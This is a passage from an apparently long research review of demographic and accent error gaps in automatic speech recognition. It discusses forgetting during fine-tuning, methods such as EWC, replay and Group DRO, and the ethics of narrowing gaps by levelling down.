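This cannot exceed k, and it reaches k only if all of one group's recordings are poor and none of the other's are. In Fair-Speech, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER was 3.03 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Poor audio would have to at least triple the error rate to produce that ratio. Noise as loud as the speech multiplied Qwen3's error rate by about 1.6, and strong echo multiplied it by less than 1.1. Even if every Black speaker had recorded in such noise and every white speaker in silence, the gap would be about 1.6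 points instead of 5.7, or 57% of white speakers' WER instead of 203%.

Differences in recording equipment could explain the smaller gaps in Fair-Speech, such as Whisper large-v3's 0.8-point (9%) gap between Black and white speakers. They could also combine with speech differences to widen a gap, as noise did for Indian accents. But the largest gaps are too big to be explained by any plausible difference between phones.

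Recording conditions could explain more of the gap in the interviews studied in 2020, which was 16 points (84%). Koenecke and colleagues matched phrases to rule out differences in wording, but the phrases still came from different recordings. If Princeville supplied a third of the Black speakers' audio, and tape multiplied errors there by 1.9, as the comparison with the documentary implies, equipment alone would raise the Black speakers' error rate from the white speakers' 19% to about 25%, accounting for 6 of the 16 points. This estimate is probably high, because it takes the documentary comparison at face value, and it still leaves about 10 points unexplained.

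Scott and colleagues found a smaller racial gap within a single collection (5 points, or 33%), which fits the idea that equipment inflated the 2020 figure. But the study had few speakers and used a list-reading task, so this could easily be a coincidence.

There is no similar bound on the harm to training. In experiments that train and test on the same collection, such as the Dutch and Scottish ones, an unknown part of the improvement could be like that in the worked case.

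## Do the gains hold on other recordings, and do other speakers lose?

Fine-tuning can make a recogniser more accurate on the collection used for training, and narrow the error gap between groups of speakers there, but make it much less accurate on other recordings. Speakers outside the fine-tuning data can also end up with more errors than before. How much they lose depends heavily on the training method, and some methods avoid most of the loss. These losses make a narrower gap harder to interpret, because the gap also shrinks when the recogniser makes more errors on the better-served group.

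### One dataset for training, four for testing

In *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper small on Fair-Speech's voice commands and measured the error gap between women and men on four test sets. One was a tenth of Fair-Speech, with speakers the model had not trained on. The other three came from different collections (out-of-domain): LibriSpeech's harder set of audiobook readings, EdAcc's video calls between friends with many accents, and CognoSpeak's clinical interviews. In CognoSpeak, 60 people answered a computerised agent's questions, and two thirds of them had dementia or mild cognitive impairment.

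| Test set | Fine-tuning | WER, women | WER, men | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | None | 7.06% | 15.23% | 8.17 | 116% |
| Fair-Speech | Plain | 5.22% | 8.39% | 3.17 | 61% |
| LibriSpeech | None | 7.31% | 7.91% | 0.59 | 8% |
| LibriSpeech | Plain | 12.57% | 13.09% | 0.52 | 4% |
| EdAcc | None | 29.11% | 31.34% | 2.23 | 8% |
| EdAcc | Plain | 39.06% | 40.83% | 1.77 | 5% |
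| CognoSpeak | None | 20.08% | 21.14% | 1.06 | 5% |
| CognoSpeak | Plain | 43.59% | 42.23% | 1.36 (women higher) | 3% (women higher) |

On Fair-Speech, plain fine-tuning cut men's WER by 45% and women's by 26%, so both gaps shrank. On the other three sets, error rates rose for everyone, and in the clinical interviews they more than doubled for women. Fair-Speech consists of short commands, so the model may have become worse at long utterances, but the study doesn't break the errors down by type.

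ElGhazaly and colleagues also trained four other versions. The balanced version used equal amounts of speech from women and men. The augmented version added copies of the recordings that a speech synthesiser had converted to a voice of the other gender. Two contrastive versions used the converted copies to change the training loss:

total loss = (1 − α) × recognition loss + α × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is low when the model assigns similar vectors to a recording and its converted copy, and different vectors to different sentences. The weight α was 0.05 in one version and 0.2 in the other. Each cell below gives the WER for women, then for men.

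| Version | Learning rate | Fair-Speech | LibriSpeech | EdAcc | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | – | 7.1 / 15.2 | 7.3 / 7.9 | 29.1 / 31.3 | 20.1 / 21.1 |
| Plain | 0.00001 | 5.2 / 8.4 | 12.6 / 13.1 | 39.1 / 40.8 | 43.6 / 42.2 |
| Contrastive, α = 0.05 | 0.00001 | 5.2 / 9.3 | 11.2 / 12.4 | 36.8 / 37.7 | 46.3 / 43.1 |
| Balanced | 0.0000001 | 5.7 / 10.1 | 8.0 / 8.8 | 26.3 / 29.1 | 16.6 / 17.5 |
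| Augmented | 0.0000001 | 5.5 / 9.9 | 8.4 / 9.3 | 26.8 / 29.5 | 17.6 / 18.7 |
| Contrastive, α = 0.2 | 0.0000001 | 5.6 / 10.1 | 8.2 / 9.0 | 26.3 / 29.1 | 19.3 / 20.8 |

The balanced version transferred best overall, and ElGhazaly and colleagues credit demographic balance. The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Both versions with the higher rate did badly on all three outside collections, while all three versions with a rate 100 times lower held up, whatever data or loss they used. The training data was also already nearly balanced, with 9,639 recordings from men and 11,537 from women, so balancing it removed at most 9% of the recordings. The study doesn't include a plain version trained at the lower rate, which would show whether balance matters.

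The low-rate versions narrowed the Fair-Speech gap less, to about 4.4 points (78 to 82% in relative terms), and their gaps on the outside collections hardly improved. ElGhazaly and colleagues describe the second contrastive version as fairer on EdAcc and CognoSpeak, but their own figures show its gap growing from 2.2 to 2.8 points (8% to 10%) on EdAcc and from 1.1 to 1.5 points (5% to 8%) on CognoSpeak. Women and men both benefited from lower error rates on these two collections. Changes of half a point in the gap mean little with so few speakers and no margins of error.

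### How forgetting happens

Fine-tuning can make a recogniser worse on speech it used to transcribe well, because the same weights process every kind of speech. The weights start at values that give a low loss on the original training data, but the gradient now comes only from the new recordings. If a weight also helps with other accents or longer sentences, the fine-tuning loss does not include the harm from changing it. After thousands of steps, the weights can be far from the values that worked for the earlier speech.

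Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Inverse-Hessian Regularization for Continual Learning in ASR*, describe two overlapping regions of weight settings, one that works well for the earlier speech and one that works well for the new speech. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights into the second region and often out of the first, although settings in the overlap would work for both. A low learning rate makes the weights less likely to leave the first region.

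Their experiment shows that training on one more accent can erase a gain. They trained a recogniser with 47 million weights on US speech from Common Voice, then on speech from England, Australia, India and Scotland in turn, without returning to earlier accents. *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning* (2026), their companion paper, gives the error rates partway through. Indian speakers' WER started at 21.4%, fell to 16.0% after the recogniser trained on Indian speech, and rose to 22.2% after it trained on Scottish speech.

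### Elastic weight consolidation

One remedy is to let the less important weights move and hold the important ones nearly still. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on new speech + (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from its old value. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how much the weight matters for earlier speech. The developers estimate it before fine-tuning by averaging the squared gradient of the loss on earlier recordings. The number λ sets how much protecting old abilities matters compared with learning the new speech.

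The penalty approximates the rise in the old loss. At the end of the original training, the old loss is near its minimum, so its slope is close to zero. The rise from a small change in a weight therefore depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards, which Fᵢ estimates. The penalty adds up these rises one weight at a time, so it ignores interactions between weights.

In a made-up model, two weights both start at 0. The loss on new speech is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², which is 1 at the start and 0 when both weights reach 1. The first weight matters a lot for earlier speech (F = 9), the second matters little (F = 1/9), and λ is 1. Plain fine-tuning moves both weights to 1 and raises the loss on earlier speech by about 4.6. EWC moves the first weight to 0.1 and the second to 0.9. This raises the loss on earlier speech by only 0.09 and still achieves 59% of the possible improvement on new speech.

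If both weights had an F of 9, both would stop at 0.1 and the model would get only 19% of the improvement. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme argue that speech recognition often resembles this second case, because accents have so much in common that the same weights matter for old and new speech. The penalty then either allows forgetting or prevents learning.

### Amazon's regional gaps

In *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues (2022) used EWC on the recogniser in Amazon's voice assistant. A program divided the assistant's users into 126 regions by longitude and latitude so that error rates differed as much as possible between regions. The researchers trained a recogniser on 10,000 hours of speech from random users, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 hours from the 35 regions with the highest error rates. For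 comparison, they trained two recognisers from scratch on 20,000 hours.

Amazon published only percentage changes from the original recogniser, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Training | Highest regional WER | Lowest regional WER | Variance between regions | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −2.9% | −4.6% | −5.3% | −1.1% |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | −3.2% | −5.8% | −7.9% | −1.3% |
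| From scratch, adding high-error regions | −2.3% | +0.2% | −5.3% | −1.0% |
| From scratch, adding random users | −0.9% | −7.3% | −12.3% | −2.1% |

EWC did slightly better than plain fine-tuning on every measure, and the regions' error rates moved closer together overall. But the lowest regional error rate fell by a larger percentage than the highest, so the ratio of highest to lowest rose by about 3%. The absolute gap shrank only if the highest rate was originally more than 1.8 times the lowest, and Amazon didn't publish either rate.

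The experiment is also a weak test of EWC, because there was little forgetting to prevent. Plain fine-tuning already lowered the overall error rate. Trinh and colleagues credit the small learning rate, and note that the original training data included some speech from the high-error regions. They didn't tune λ or report margins of error for differences of a few tenths of a per cent.

*Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test with Whisper small on children's speech, where privacy law gives developers a reason to avoid storing old recordings. The researchers fine-tuned the model on ten batches of tutoring sessions, with about 12 hours in each batch. With plain fine-tuning, the WER rose from 21.42% after the first batch to 22.27% after the tenth. With EWC, it fell to 21.11% by the fifth batch and stayed there. Ahadzi and colleagues attribute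 this plateau to the similarity of the batches, but an EWC penalty strong enough to stop the model learning would also produce one.

### Adapters, averaging and replay

Training an adapter can cause forgetting even though the original weights stay frozen, because the recogniser's output depends on both. Ugan, Pham and Waibel (2025), in *Weight Factorization and Centralization for Continual Learning in Speech Recognition*, trained an adapter for Whisper on conversations that mix Mandarin and English. With the adapter switched on, the WER for Turkish rose from 16.7% to 151.8%. When they averaged adapters trained on three different collections, the WER for Turkish was 15.4%, slightly better than the original Whisper's. After a second round with three more collections, the averaged adapter improved recognition of mixed-language speech only about 60% as much as a single adapter trained on all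 six collections together.

Restricting fine-tuning to part of the recogniser also trades accuracy on the new language against accuracy on earlier ones. In *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026), adapters caused less forgetting than training all the weights, but accuracy on earlier languages still fell noticeably. Adapting only the decoder kept the English WER at 18.27%, but left a character error rate of 34.68% for Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu. Adapting only the encoder gave a lower character error rate for Lelepa, 29.87%, but a higher English WER, 31.26%.

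Replay mixes some older recordings into the new training data, so the gradient reflects both. Chauhan, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Reality Gap*, compared replay with EWC on calls to rural health and farming helplines in India, and measured forgetting on clean read Hindi. In the adapter rows, the calls arrived in sequence, as they would at a clinic. Replay added 300 older calls and 300 clean recordings to every 1,600 new calls.

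| Training | WER, helpline calls | WER, clean Hindi | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.72% | 11.60% | 30.1 | 260% |
| All weights | 30.90% | 22.88% | 8.0 | 35% |
| Adapter | 35.02% | 17.41% | 17.6 | 101% |
| Adapter with EWC | 34.55% | 16.36% | 18.2 | 111% |
| Adapter with replay | 34.11% | 14.27% | 19.8 | 139% |
| Adapter with both | 34.66% | 14.15% | 20.5 | 145% |

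Replay reduced the forgetting caused by the plain adapter by 54%, while EWC alone reduced it by 18%. Replay also reduced forgetting by 56% on a second general collection that supplied none of the replayed recordings, so the model had not just memorised one style of clean speech. EWC's penalty weight, λ, needed careful tuning because values of 1,000 or more stopped the adapter from learning anything useful.

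Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often can't get its original training data for replay. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme's method doesn't need that data during fine-tuning, only an estimate of how sensitive the earlier loss is to each change in the model. After ordinary fine-tuning, it shrinks the changes that would do the most harm and keeps the rest. When it was applied after fine-tuning on each of the five accents, all five ended with a lower WER than at the start. The method in their companion paper stores one recording per earlier accent and uses it to decide which changes to keep. It closed 60% of the gap between plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each accent.

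These accent results come from a small recogniser tested on recordings similar to its training data. The methods may not work as well with large models or on recordings from other sources.

### Is a gap smaller if the better-served group got worse?

In the helpline table, the plain adapter has a smaller gap on both measures than the adapter with replay, but a higher error rate on both kinds of speech. Training all the weights narrowed the gap by 22.1 points, but 11.3 of those came from worse performance on clean Hindi.

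These figures compare kinds of recording as well as speakers. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme found the same problem between accents within Common Voice.

| Recogniser | WER, US | WER, Indian | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on US speech only | 15.4% | 21.4% | 6.0 | 39% |
| Plain fine-tuning on four more accents | 18.2% | 22.2% | 4.0 | 22% |
| Fine-tuning with their method | 15.0% | 19.0% | 4.0 | 27% |

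The two fine-tuned recognisers have the same absolute gap, and plain fine-tuning has the smaller relative gap. But plain fine-tuning made recognition worse for both groups, while the other method improved it for both. A gap can also widen when recognition improves for both groups, as the gender gap did in the Artie experiment.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. They reject it in most uses of machine learning. Their main argument is that accuracy isn't scarce, so raising a recogniser's error rate for American speakers harms them without helping Indian speakers. They add that levelling down shows too little concern for the people it claims to help. In 1971, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming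 pools instead of desegregating them. Neither Black nor white residents could then use the pools, but the closure still insulted Black residents.

Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would still see a smaller gap as better in at least one respect, even if nobody benefits. But few philosophers think only equality matters, and most who value it would also count the extra errors and could judge the result worse overall.

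A more practical defence of levelling down applies when people compete. If an employer ranks job applicants by automatic transcripts of their interviews, fewer errors for the better-served group could hurt the other applicants. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage in a contest for something scarce. They also accept it as a temporary form of pressure. A county in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered same-sex marriage, and a developer could withhold a model's full accuracy until it works acceptably for every group. Neither defence fits captions or dictation, where an accurate transcript for one person does not disadvantage anyone else.

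Many cases in fine-tuning are less clear, because the loss is a side effect of training that helps the worse-served group. Training on Southern queries alone, for example, slightly raised Google's error rate for Mainstream American English. Someone who gives priority to the worse-served group could accept such a loss if it were unavoidable. Developers can test whether it is unavoidable by trying replay or a lower learning rate and checking whether the worse-served group keeps its gain.

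Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead of requiring equality. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the details of such a rule matter. A developer could satisfy a rule that equal shares of each group must get usable transcripts by lowering the share in every group, even though the rule sounds like a minimum standard. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which prevents this. For a speech recogniser, the baseline could be each group's error rate before fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning on the five accents would then fail this standard, despite its smaller gap.

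### One model for everyone, or one for each group?

Separate models avoid forgetting altogether, because training one group's model doesn't change the others. In Vander Eeckt and Van hamme's accent experiment, separate models for each accent had an average WER of 12.2%, compared with 13.2% for the best single model. WER was 16.0% for Indian speakers and 15.4% for US speakers, a gap of only 0.6 points, or 4%. That comparison makes the approach look better than it is, because US speakers kept the original model. Between the best- and worst-served of the five accents, the absolute gap fell from 8.7 to 7.1 points, but the relative gap rose from 69% to 80%. The experiment also omits the most obvious comparison, a single model trained on all five accents at once.

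Two studies of Arabic dialects compare separate models for each dialect with one joint model, and they reach opposite recommendations. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper medium on eight dialects and recommends separate models, which had an average WER of 46.71%, against 48.21% for the joint model. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2025), separate models also had the lower WER, by 8.42% on average, but the paper favours a joint model because the separate ones did worse on other dialects. Character error rates were closer in both studies. The studies disagree mainly about whether a small gain for the expected dialect is worth more errors when someone speaks a different one.

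Adapters are a compromise. In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) added one adapter to Whisper small for each of six non-native English accents. When the system doesn't know the speaker's accent, it averages all six adapters.

| Training | WER, non-native | WER, native (LibriSpeech) | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
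|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.77% | 5.78% | 8.0 | 138% |
| All weights | 12.21% | 7.90% | 4.3 | 55% |
| One shared adapter | 12.32% | 6.32% | 6.0 | 95% |
| Six accent adapters, averaged | 11.77% | 5.81% | 6.0 | 103% |

The averaged adapters gave non-native speakers the lowest error rate of the four and barely raised it for native speakers. Training all the weights produced the smallest gap, but more than half of the narrowing came from extra errors for native speakers. It also raised error rates for non-native accents that the researchers had left out of training.

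Knowing the speaker's accent helped further. The best results came from giving the adapter for that accent half the weight and splitting the rest among the other five. Using only the matching adapter was worse than averaging all six equally. Each adapter was trained on less than three hours of audio from three speakers, so the other accents probably added useful variety.

Any system that treats groups differently has to identify the speaker's group. Speakers could state it themselves, but they may not want to tell a phone their ethnicity, and many belong to several groups or change how they speak depending on the listener. The system could also infer the group from the voice, but Google's classifier missed most of the African American English queries in one human-checked set, so a system that relied on it would have sent those speakers to the wrong model. Ugan and colleagues object more generally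 that the boundaries between kinds of speech are blurred, and that users expect a recogniser to work without being told who is speaking.

Mistakes in identification can cancel the benefit. Separate models beat a pooled one only if the share of speakers sent to the wrong model is below:

(pooled WER − own-model WER) / (wrong-model WER − own-model WER)

In the Scottish experiment, north-east callers had a WER of 24.0% with their own region's model and 30.8% with the other region's. If a pooled model had given them 25%, separate models would have been worse for them if the system had sent more than about 15% of them to the wrong model. The two Scottish services can avoid this problem because the number a person dials usually indicates the region, but a nationwide voice assistant can't identify a user's region this way.

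## Do training methods aimed at the gap itself do better?

Some methods designed to narrow the gap do so more than ordinary fine-tuning, but not reliably, and large differences between groups remain. In the most direct test on accents, combining three such methods with ordinary training lowered Whisper's average word error rate (WER) by 10% compared with ordinary fine-tuning alone, but did not shrink the spread between the best- and worst-served accents.

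### What ordinary fine-tuning minimises

Ordinary fine-tuning, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model weights that give the lowest average loss over the training recordings. If speakers fall into groups, that average is:

average loss = Σ (n_g / N) × L_g

L_g is the average loss for group g, n_g is the group's number of recordings, and N is the total number of recordings. Each group's weight is therefore its share of the recordings, however badly the model performs on it.

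The simplest remedy is to change each group's share of the training data. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, tried this on a recogniser for Amazon's voice assistant. They had no demographic data on individual users, so they used the census to pick 431 ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one demographic category, which they don't name. Users there supplied 0.8% of the training data and had a WER 56.3% higher than everyone else's.

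The researchers raised that share to 9.0% by adding recordings transcribed by a stronger recogniser. In a separate test, they kept the original data and added an input that marks which of the two cohorts a speaker belongs to. Amazon published only relative figures, so the table sets the better-served cohort's original WER to 100.

| Training | WER index, better-served | WER index, worse-served | Absolute gap (index points) | Relative gap |
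|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 156.3 | 56.3 | 56.3% |
| More recordings | 101.6 | 148.5 | 46.9 | 46.2% |
| Cohort input | 101.6 | 140.7 | 39.1 | 38.5% |
| Both | 101.6 | 142.2 | 40.6 | 40.0% |

The cohort input cut both gaps by nearly a third, a larger reduction than came from increasing the cohort's share of the data elevenfold. Combining the two methods brought no further benefit. Dheram and colleagues attribute this to the use of ZIP codes, which are a poor guide to how people speak. When they trained a classifier to recognise the cohort by sound, it classified only 40% of the added recordings as belonging to the cohort.

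### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the fixed shares with group weights that depend on the losses. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the version that most later work uses. Its objective ignores the average and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

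worst-group loss = the largest L_g

In practice, the training program gives each group a weight q_g. After each batch it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then rescales them all to add up to 1:

new q_g = q_g × exp(η × L_g) / Σ (q × exp(η × L) over all groups)

The number η sets how fast the group weights shift. The program then updates the model with each group's gradient multiplied by its group weight.

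Suppose group A has a loss of 0.5 and group B a loss of 1.0, both start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.1. The update multiplies A's weight by exp(0.05), or 1.051, and B's by exp(0.1), or 1.105. After rescaling, A has a weight of 0.4875 and B has 0.5125.

One update has little effect, but the shifts add up for as long as B's loss stays higher. To see the effect on the model, suppose that raising one of its internal weights lowers A's loss (a gradient of −1) and raises B's (a gradient of +0.8). In the table, the losses and gradients stay constant.

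| Training | Group weight, A | Group weight, B | Combined gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with 10% of recordings from B | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.82 | Helps A, harms B |
| Group DRO, at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | Helps A, harms B |
| Group DRO, after 1 update | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.08 | Helps A, harms B |
| Group DRO, after 20 updates | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.32 | Helps B, harms A |
| Group DRO, after 100 updates | 0.01 | 0.99 | +0.79 | Helps B, harms A |

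In real training, B's loss would fall once the updates favoured it, and the group weights would stop shifting when the two losses were equal. But B's loss may not be able to fall that far, for instance because the sounds in B's speech vary more. Nearly all the weight then ends up on B, and recognition gets worse for group A with little benefit to anyone.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on images and text. In one task, a network classified people in celebrity photos as blond or not blond. Few of the blond people in the training photos were men, so the network could use gender as a shortcut. Ordinary training and Group DRO both reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst-served group, because both fitted the training photos almost perfectly. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so Group DRO had no worst group to favour.

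The researchers then added a strong penalty on large model weights, which stopped the models from fitting the training data perfectly. The error rate on the worst-served group was then 62.2% with ordinary training and 13.3% with Group DRO, though Group DRO had a higher average error rate (6.5%, compared with 4.2%). Stopping training early worked about as well as the penalty, which is encouraging for speech recognition because fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data.

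Sampling every group equally often can provide much of this benefit without shifting weights. In a broader comparison on the same photos, it raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 47.8% to 83.3%, while Group DRO reached 88.9%. On a text task, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, and only Group DRO helped.

### Spectral decoupling and invariant risk minimisation

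Two other methods change the loss without singling out the worst group. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, describe how a network that already gets the right answer from one easily learned feature has almost no loss left, so the gradient is too small to teach it other useful features. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

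loss = ordinary loss + (λ / 2) × Σ (logit)²

The penalty keeps the model from becoming too confident, so it continues to learn from examples it already gets right. The formula contains no group labels, so any effect on a gap is indirect.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the recordings into environments, such as accents or types of microphone. It then adds this penalty:

penalty = Σ over environments of (slope of that environment's loss with respect to w)²

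Here w is a number that multiplies all the model's output scores. If a larger w would help with one accent and a smaller w with another, the slopes are not zero and the penalty is positive. The penalty is meant to discourage features that predict the right words in some environments but not in others.

### Twenty-six accents

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, compared all these methods on EdAcc, the collection of video calls between friends. They trained adapters for five sizes of Whisper and two of SeamlessM4T, a speech and translation model from Meta. Their combined method uses a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the other three losses. The ordinary and Group DRO losses each have a weight of 1, while the other two have weights of 0.06 and 0.01, so the method mostly minimises the average loss plus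 the loss of the worst-served accent.

The table below shows results for the largest model of each family. The average WER counts all 26 accents equally, and the spread is the highest accent's WER minus the lowest's. The study's summary table doesn't give those two rates separately, so the table below divides the spread by the average WER. This understates the gap relative to the lowest WER, which is below the average.

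| Training | Whisper: average WER | Spread (points) | Spread / average | SeamlessM4T: average WER | Spread (points) | Spread / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 114.0 | 196% | 65.3% | 52.7 | 81% |
| Ordinary | 26.7% | 30.1 | 113% | 29.4% | 43.3 | 147% |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 | 113% | 28.1% | 36.0 | 128% |
| Spectral decoupling | 35.7% | 31.5 | 88% | 26.3% | 28.5 | 108% |
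| IRM | 38.3% | 53.2 | 139% | 32.8% | 48.6 | 148% |
| Combined | 24.1% | 30.8 | 128% | 27.1% | 37.6 | 139% |

The combined method's WER was 58.7% lower than the untuned Whisper's but only 9.7% lower than ordinary fine-tuning's. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 31.6 of the 34.2 percentage points of improvement. The reductions for SeamlessM4T were similar, at 58.5% and 7.8%.

Whisper's spread was 0.7 points wider with the combined method than with ordinary fine-tuning. The combined method had the lower average WER in all seven models, but its spread was narrower in three and wider in four. It is therefore better described as a modest improvement in accuracy than as a fairness method.

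Used alone, the targeted methods gave every Whisper model a higher average WER than ordinary fine-tuning did. Group DRO and spectral decoupling did much better with SeamlessM4T, where both beat ordinary fine-tuning on average WER and on spread. With the large SeamlessM4T model, spectral decoupling also beat the combined method on both measures. Swain, Maji and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between Whisper and SeamlessM4T.

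The untuned figures also make all the fine-tuning look more impressive than it probably is. A spread of 114 points means Whisper's WER was above 100% for at least one accent, which requires many inserted words. On the same collection, ElGhazaly and colleagues found a WER of about 30% for untuned Whisper small, while this study found 67.8%. Averaging by accent could explain part of the difference, but decoding settings or text cleaning probably matter too.

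EdAcc has only 40 hours of speech, or about an hour and a half per accent on average, often from just a few people. Italian and Romanian speakers' error rates differed by nearly 20 points, although the two languages are closely related. With so few speakers and no margins of error, a change of a few points in the spread means little.

### Gender gaps in 16 languages

In a 2024 study, Swain and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large on European Parliament speeches, with a separate model for each of 16 languages. They also tested adapter fusion, which trains one adapter with the ordinary loss, one with Group DRO and one with spectral decoupling, then trains another layer to combine them.

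| Training | WER, women | WER, men | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 12.4% | 13.3% | 0.9 | 7% |
| Ordinary adapter | 9.9% | 10.5% | 0.6 | 6% |
| Group DRO | 10.3% | 10.5% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Spectral decoupling | 10.4% | 10.8% | 0.4 | 4% |
| Adapter fusion | 9.4% | 10.0% | 0.6 | 6% |

The averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that only adapter fusion reduced the gender gap without a significant loss of accuracy. All four other methods had lower error rates and smaller gaps than LoRA. Fusion lowered both error rates by half a point compared with the ordinary adapter, but did not change the gap. Some of the extra accuracy may come simply from the added layer.

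Group DRO had the smallest gap, but only by levelling down. Women's error rate was higher than with the ordinary adapter, and men's was the same. Swain and colleagues point out that the choice of method depends on one's idea of fairness. Adapter fusion is the better choice for someone who cares most about the worst-served group, and Group DRO for someone who cares about equality.

The results for individual languages, in the same paper's appendix, cast doubt on even that trade-off. Averaged over the 16 languages, the gap is 0.4 points for the ordinary adapter, 0.5 for Group DRO and adapter fusion, and 0.6 for spectral decoupling, all between 4% and 6% in relative terms. By these figures, none of the targeted methods narrowed the gap. It was small to begin with, so the study is a weak test of whether they could narrow a large one.

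### When the loss picks the wrong group

Group DRO treats the group with the highest loss as the one the model serves worst. In speech recognition this is often wrong, because the loss for a recording is summed over its whole length. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token sentence has a loss of about 1.1 and a 40-token sentence has a loss of about 4.2, though the model is equally accurate on both. A group that speaks in longer sentences therefore seems worse served than it is.

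*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in two pretrained models, MMS and XLS-R, fine-tuned on several languages at once. The Spanish recordings were long, so Group DRO gave Spanish extra weight even though it was among the languages the models recognised best. Some groups also have losses that training cannot remove, for instance because of noise. Such a group can keep the highest loss throughout training and receive nearly all the weight, as group B does in the worked example.

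Dividing each loss by the recording's length made the results worse, because it also shrank the gradient from long recordings, which contain the most information. Bartelds and colleagues instead built batches with equal total durations, each from a single language, and changed the weight update:

new q_g ∝ q_g × exp(η × L_g / (q_g + α))

A group that already has a large weight now gets a smaller increase. With the losses from the worked example and α set to 0.1, the group weights settle at 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, instead of approaching 0 and 1.

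CTC-DRO, named after the loss it uses, was tested in 14 settings with six languages each. Plain Group DRO raised the average character error rate (CER) in all 14 and raised the CER of the worst-served language in seven. CTC-DRO lowered the worst-served language's CER in all 14, by up to 47.1%, and lowered the average in 13.

| Languages and model | Training | Highest CER | Lowest CER | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
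|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set with Cantonese, XLS-R | Ordinary | 97.2% (Cantonese) | 8.1% (Italian) | 89.1 | 1,100% |
| Set with Cantonese, XLS-R | Group DRO | 102.9% (Cantonese) | 6.7% (Italian) | 96.2 | 1,436% |
| Set with Cantonese, XLS-R | CTC-DRO | 51.4% (Cantonese) | 8.2% (Italian) | 43.2 | 527% |
| Set with Japanese, MMS | Ordinary | 90.0% (Japanese) | 5.4% (German) | 84.6 | 1,567% |
| Set with Japanese, MMS | Group DRO | 62.2% (Japanese) | 8.4% (Spanish) | 53.8 | 640% |
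| Set with Japanese, MMS | CTC-DRO | 57.5% (Japanese) | 9.3% (Spanish) | 48.2 | 518% |

In the Cantonese set, CTC-DRO halved both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy in the other languages. In the Japanese set, accuracy fell in all five other languages, and German's error rate doubled to 10.9%. The average CER still fell, from 26.0% to 24.3%, because Japanese improved so much.

The smallest improvements may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated two of the language sets with four random starting points each, in one set XLS-R's CER on the worst language averaged 1.5 points higher with CTC-DRO than without it. The larger improvements persisted.

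Reducing error gaps between languages is also a different problem from reducing them between accents. Cantonese and Japanese use thousands of characters, which a model must learn from a few hours of speech at most, and this leaves a lot of avoidable error. Two accents of English share a writing system and most of their vocabulary. Nobody has yet shown that CTC-DRO works as well for accents as it does for languages.

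*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied Group DRO to pretraining on untranscribed audio in five languages. Its groups are four codebooks rather than groups of speakers. Each codebook is a random list of sound patterns that supplies labels the model learns to predict. Here too, the weights collapsed onto one group unless uneven weights were penalised. Without the penalty, the hardest codebook received all the weight, and the average WER after fine-tuning was 9.1%, compared with 8.9% for equal weights. With the penalty, it was 8.4%.

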